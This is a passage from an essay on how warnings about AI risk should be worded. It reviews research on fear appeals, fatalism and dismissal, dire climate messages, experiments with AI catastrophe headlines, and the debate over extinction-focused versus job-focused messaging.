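> By the end of 2029, most large insurers in this country may be using AI to settle simple claims, such as a cracked windscreen, without a person checking them. Twelve specialists in insurance and AI, none of whom works for an AI company, each estimated the chance of this. Their answers ranged from 40% to 70%. They disagree mainly about how soon regulators will allow it. The change could come in any year through 2029. It would probably affect people who handle simple claims before those who handle injury claims. If you handle simple claims, you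 could ask your employer before April what it plans to do, and whether you can train on more complex ones. The specialists don't know how well this training would protect your job. They will update their forecast in June and explain any changes.

The warning names the type of claim, as a flood warning names streets, so a clerk who handles injury claims can see that the danger is probably less immediate for them. The sentence about "any year" is meant to stop people from assuming that the change will come at the end of the period. The warning presents the range as a spread of separate opinions because a reader might otherwise take it as a single calculation with a margin of error.

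The principles of clear wording probably apply to AI as well, since people have to understand a message about any danger before they can use it. It is less certain that giving probabilities would also help with AI. *Communicating forecast uncertainty* cites a study in which Americans saw weather forecasts about 115 times a month, so they get plenty of practice comparing forecasts with results. A clerk might see a numerical forecast about insurance work once a year and wait three years to find out how it turned out.

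LeClerc also made sure the odds in the road-salting game were accurate. For example, it froze on about 11% of the nights when the stated chance of freezing was 10% to 16%. AI forecasters have no such record of accuracy, and many of their recent forecasts were too low. If AI forecasts work like the game, people who have seen several bad ones may get little benefit from a good one.

The advice to ask an employer about its plans is the weakest part of the warning. Asking takes little effort and might produce useful information, but no experiment described here tested whether it helps. It could also have a social benefit like the one in the Hiroshima message, since a clerk who asks openly about AI may make it easier for colleagues to admit that they are worried too, but this is also untested.

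It is also unclear how people would respond to the disagreement among the specialists. Disaster officials usually try to settle their differences before issuing a warning, and people who receive a vague or inconsistent one often choose the most hopeful interpretation. A clerk who wants to stay calm could remember only the 40%, and an anxious colleague only the 70%. Researchers could check for this by asking readers a week later what range the specialists gave.

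## Messages that have led to fatalism or dismissal

People who hear a frightening warning sometimes dismiss it as false, and sometimes become fatalistic, believing the warning but thinking that nothing can be done. In experiments, frightening messages have usually persuaded people and on average have not backfired, although many communicators worry that fear causes dismissal and fatalism. The evidence is weaker for dangers with no known remedy, and some warnings present AI as such a danger.

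Fatalism and dismissal can lead to the same behavior. An insurance clerk who thinks AI companies are exaggerating may ignore a retraining course, and so may a colleague who thinks AI will take every office job whatever anyone does. But the clerk needs evidence about what AI can do, while the colleague already accepts that and needs evidence that some response would help. Either of them could also be right, since warnings can be exaggerated and some harms are unavoidable.

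### Fatalism about nuclear accidents and earthquakes

A factual mistake can produce fatalism, as it did among residents near the Koeberg nuclear plant in Cape Town. Francioli (2016), in *Investigating the knowledge and preparedness of proximal residents to a general-emergency event*, used questionnaires from 203 people in five nearby suburbs. Many thought an accident would be like an atomic bomb, incinerating everything for several kilometres within minutes. They saw no point in preparing for something they couldn't survive.

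These residents overestimated how bad a reactor accident would be, and the mistake made them passive. A reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, and people nearby may well have time to leave. A more frightening leaflet would probably have confirmed the residents' view, whereas an accurate one would have made an accident sound less terrible and preparation more worthwhile.

Only 26 of the 203 had an emergency plan or a pack of supplies. Fatalism was only part of the explanation, because some of the others thought the plant was safe and some expected the authorities to tell them what to do. People in the suburbs closest to the plant tended to be better informed and to feel safer. Some knew someone who worked there, so their confidence may have come from acquaintances rather than leaflets.

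The psychologist John McClure studied fatalism about earthquakes in New Zealand. Pictures of flattened streets can suggest that an earthquake destroys everything and that strengthening a house is pointless. McClure and colleagues found that people became less fatalistic when they learned that well-built structures had survived. The survival of these structures shows that damage depends partly on construction, which people can change.

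For AI, a similar message might compare two insurers that bought the same software, one of which laid off its claims handlers while the other retrained them. This suggestion is an inference from earthquake research, and the comparison would be honest only if the second insurer were reasonably typical. If a campaigner had to search a hundred firms to find one that retrained its staff, the message would counter fatalism by giving people false hope.

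### Witte's account of fear

The best-known theory of why fear can backfire is the extended parallel process model, which communication researcher Kim Witte introduced in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). The model covers fear appeals, which are messages that describe a serious and likely harm to persuade people to follow some advice. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applies the model to environmental and technological dangers.

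According to the model, a person first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they stop there. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. In 1988 US health authorities advised 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they thought radon was not very dangerous or that their own house had little of it.

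If the threat seems large, the person then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will buy some, which Witte calls controlling the danger. Someone who is afraid but thinks it is too late to prevent the cancer will instead try to control the fear, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the message is manipulative.

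The perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they deal with the danger or with their fear. Witte also proposes a critical point at which perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. A person with moderate faith in sunscreen may use more of it as warnings become more alarming, until the danger seems overwhelming and they give up.

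In this account, fatalism can cause dismissal. A clerk might call AI a fad because they have already concluded that no retraining would help. A survey that asked only whether the clerk believed the forecast would not reveal this reason.

Witte's model fits collective dangers less well. Witte counts angry protests by people living near a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, like denying the danger or ignoring the reactor. But protests can persuade a government to close the reactor, which removes the danger. Since households have no equivalent of evacuation for AI, an angry letter to a politician might be one of the more useful things a worried person could do.

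### Whether frightening messages backfire

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 separate samples totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one, or with none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening messages moved people toward the advice, with an effect size of 0.29. This means that a random person who saw the frightening message had roughly a 58% chance of being closer to the advice than a random person who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

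Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked more closely at what the messages told people about the recommended action. They combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people. The two analyses share many experiments and one author, so they are not independent. The table gives the average effects from both analyses. A negative number would mean the messages backfired.

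| Frightening messages | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Bigsby and Albarracín |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| With any statement that the action works or is feasible | 0.43 | – |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | – |
| Stating that the action works | – | 0.35 |
| Silent on whether it works | – | 0.18 |
| Casting doubt on whether it works | – | 0.23 |
| Stating that people can do it | – | 0.29 |
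| Silent on whether people can do it | – | 0.31 |
| Stating that it is difficult | – | 0.09 |
| On environmental or social topics | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Messages worked better when they assured people that the action was effective, as Witte's model predicts, but they still worked without that assurance. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no detectable difference. When messages called the action difficult, the average effect fell to 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero, but the messages did not clearly backfire.

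Supporters of Witte's model can answer that readers may already know a remedy that a message leaves out. A leaflet about tooth decay, for example, need not mention that brushing helps. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy are a harder test, and on average they didn't backfire either. But their doubts could be mild. One told people that they could still catch HIV while using a condom, and a condom that occasionally fails is still a remedy. A warning that AI may kill everyone describes a danger that an ordinary reader can do much less about.

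A stricter analysis gives the model more support. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only the six experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect size of 0.31. Fear without a remedy seems to have had no effect, rather than a harmful one.

Some individual experiments found a reversal. In one that Tannenbaum and colleagues include, the effect was −0.60 when the message made the action seem hard and 1.40 when it made the action seem easy, but each figure came from only 22 people. In another, with almost 280 people in each comparison, the corresponding effects were −0.01 and 0.81. The larger experiment suggests that efficacy can matter a great deal, but that frightening people without giving them a sense of efficacy may simply have no effect.

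Most of this research is also about health, and about what people think or intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that article, fear made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

Persuasion also doesn't necessarily make beliefs more accurate. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, intended to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. This is one result among many. The researchers would not have detected it if they had asked only about vaccination plans.

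### What is left of the advice against fear

Health organizations disagree about using fear in their messages. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours it, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers it ineffective. A common compromise, found for example in ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, is that frightening messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk.

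The experiments support including a remedy that works, but not leaving out a frightening fact because it might backfire. They also give little reason to exaggerate. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers had used at least three levels of fear, and the most frightening messages did no better than the moderate ones (a difference of −0.05, well within the range of chance).

Frightening messages also had about twice the effect when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, rather than something they must keep doing, such as exercising. If this applies to AI, asking the clerk to attend one meeting about the firm's plans should work better than asking for constant vigilance. However, this comparison is between different experiments, and those about one-off actions may have differed in other ways too.

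### Dire messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI than tooth decay is, because one person's actions barely affect the outcome. The best-known evidence that warnings can backfire comes from *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011), which proposed that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that some people protect this belief by denying global warming.

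The first experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* involved 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley. A dire message that presented global warming as unsolvable made students who strongly believed in a just world more sceptical that it was happening, while a dire message that presented it as solvable made them less sceptical. Students with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern.

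The second experiment was meant to temporarily strengthen or weaken people's belief in a just world. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences before answering questions about climate change. Half worked on sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others on sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail".

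If the theory is right, the problem is hopelessness rather than fear, since both messages in the first experiment were dire. It would also be a case of dismissal, because people changed their minds about whether climate change was real. But the samples were very small, especially for a claim about differences between types of people. Ten years later, both researchers helped run a replication. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), which reported it, still described psychologists as disagreeing about whether dire and solvable messages raise or lower belief.

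Larger tests of well-known climate messages are a further reason for caution, because they suggest that a message can be highly cited without being very persuasive. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, reran experiments on three highly cited strategies and found limited evidence that they persuade people. The five replications averaged about 640 participants, more than six times as many as Feinberg and Willer's first experiment. The researchers then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, and six had a statistically significant effect.

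In an even larger experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested messages and exercises in 63 countries. A message of doom and gloom made people more willing to share information about climate change, but it reduced the effort they put into a task that led to tree planting.

*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* covers 51,224 participants from 60 countries. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of 11 treatments or to a literary passage. Participants then rated their agreement with four statements about climate change and with nine policies. They could also choose to do a deliberately tedious tree-planting task, which involved searching for particular combinations of numbers.

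Sharing a post takes a few seconds, while searching through numbers takes patience. The gloomy message may have made people feel that planting a few trees was pointless, which would be fatalism. Or it may have just put them in a bad mood, and few people enjoy a dull task when they're in a bad mood. Less effort is not evidence of dismissal, because a person can fully believe in climate change and still not want to search through numbers.

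The result suggests that reach is a poor way to judge a message about AI. A gloomy video might reach millions of people and make them less inclined to do anything difficult.

### Headlines about AI catastrophe

The best evidence on catastrophic warnings about AI concerns whether they distract people from harms AI is already causing, rather than whether they lead to fatalism or dismissal. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on this question, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

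One group read five headlines about AI threatening humanity, each with a short introduction. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

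| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
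| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

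The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so on average readers didn't dismiss them. Six of the seven changes for present harms were also increases, though most were too small to distinguish from chance. The seventh was a fall of 0.42 in how serious people thought present harms would be. This is the best evidence that the headlines distracted people from present harms, but the fall did not recur in the larger third experiment.

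In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. They were asked about the likelihood over the next ten years, so a low answer could mean they expect AI to improve slowly or expect very capable AI to be safe. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how fast people expect AI to improve. They also don't show whether the headlines made people feel helpless.

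The essay *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the result and argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. That goes further than the evidence, because even if readers can worry about two things at once, newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

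### The argument against extinction messages

Even if warnings of extinction aren't a distraction, they may be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Their reasons are that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

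A test in October 2025 compared 18 messages about AI among 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and the risk of extinction. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first overall, and children also did well. Extinction ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

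The test is reasonable evidence about which theme people prefer, but it can't show that messages about extinction fail. One theme has to rank last, even if all 18 messages would have moved people compared with no message. With only three messages for each theme, the wording also matters. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

The psychological argument is also weaker than it looks. In the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined, messages containing the word "death" still had a positive effect when measured on the same day. The effect may have been smaller than that of other messages (0.16 compared with 0.34), but the researchers did not find a reliable difference. Those messages were about one person's death from something like smoking, so they may be a poor guide to how people react to messages about human extinction. Experiments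 on covid-19 cases show that teaching can reduce errors in judging exponential growth, so campaigners could explain it rather than avoid it.

Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that few people were searching online for "AI extinction", and that three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement. But they cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. That is about the same as the 57% who were concerned about jobs in a 2025 survey by one of the organizations behind the paper. Concern about human survival was also widespread in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, so people evidently can take the idea seriously, whether or not it leads them to protest.

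Concern about jobs does not reliably lead to political action either. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. An insurance clerk moved by a message about jobs might take bookkeeping lessons instead of signing a petition.

### The case for saying it plainly

Some people think that anyone who believes AI could kill everyone should say so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did so in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Trippenbach and colleagues cite that title as an example of a message likely to trigger people's defences.

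One argument for plain speaking is that listeners need to know what the speaker thinks. If a researcher who mainly fears extinction talks only about jobs, the public can't judge the researcher's main concern. People may also feel manipulated if they find out later, and in Witte's model, feeling manipulated is one way people reject a message.

A message's subject also affects which remedies make sense. Someone worried about jobs may want retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would stop a company from building a dangerous system. Campaigners who hope that concern about jobs will lead to rules to prevent extinction need a reason to think it will. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concern about jobs would make AI a more important political issue and so create demand for regulation in general. That is plausible, but a test of which messages people find compelling can't confirm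 it.

Plain speaking has its own problems. A sincere forecast can still be wrong, and a book title that sounds certain leaves out the wide disagreement among experts. Telling people that everyone will die, without mentioning anything that could prevent it, also comes close to the situation in which Witte expects people to give up. A speaker could reduce both problems, and still speak plainly, by giving a probability, explaining why others disagree and naming a policy that might help.

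The two sides partly answer different questions. Trippenbach and colleagues want to know what will mobilize people, and they recommend vivid stories of harm from AI "regardless of how common they may be". This may be good advice for a campaign, but they acknowledge that such stories can lead people to think a harm is more common than it is. Warnings of extinction can also distort people's sense of risk if they overstate the probability. A communicator who cares about accuracy should choose which risks to discuss by how likely and serious they are, and then describe them clearly.

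### Measuring fatalism about AI

Surveys that measure worry about AI or support for regulating it give only indirect evidence of fatalism. In the 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents described AI as something that happens to them, and 57% of students felt daunted by the future. But a person can feel powerless against technology companies and still think a government could control those companies.

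A large majority of Americans support safety standards for AI companies, and they may well believe such rules could work. But people often don't act on what they tell a survey, as Battiston and colleagues found with petitions. Fatalism could explain this, but so could forgetfulness or a dislike of online forms.

A better survey would ask when people expect AI to be able to do most office work, and then how strongly they agree that "nothing people or governments do will change how AI affects jobs". Someone who expects it by 2032 and strongly agrees with the statement is fatalistic. Someone who thinks it will never happen has rejected the forecast, and may have no clear opinion about what governments could do.

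The survey should also ask about individual and collective action separately. The clerk may think one letter to a politician is useless but a law would help. Someone who thinks this isn't fatalistic and is probably right about how much influence one person has.

An experiment could test whether warnings lead to fatalism or dismissal. One group would read a dire but accurate forecast about office work, a second would read the same forecast with evidence that a particular policy had protected workers in a similar situation, and a third would read neither. If the first group expected the change later than the third group did, the warning would have led to dismissal. If the first group expected it at the same time or sooner, but more of its members agreed that nothing would help, the warning would have led to fatalism. The second group's answers would show whether evidence of a remedy prevents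 these responses, as the survival of well-built structures did for earthquakes.
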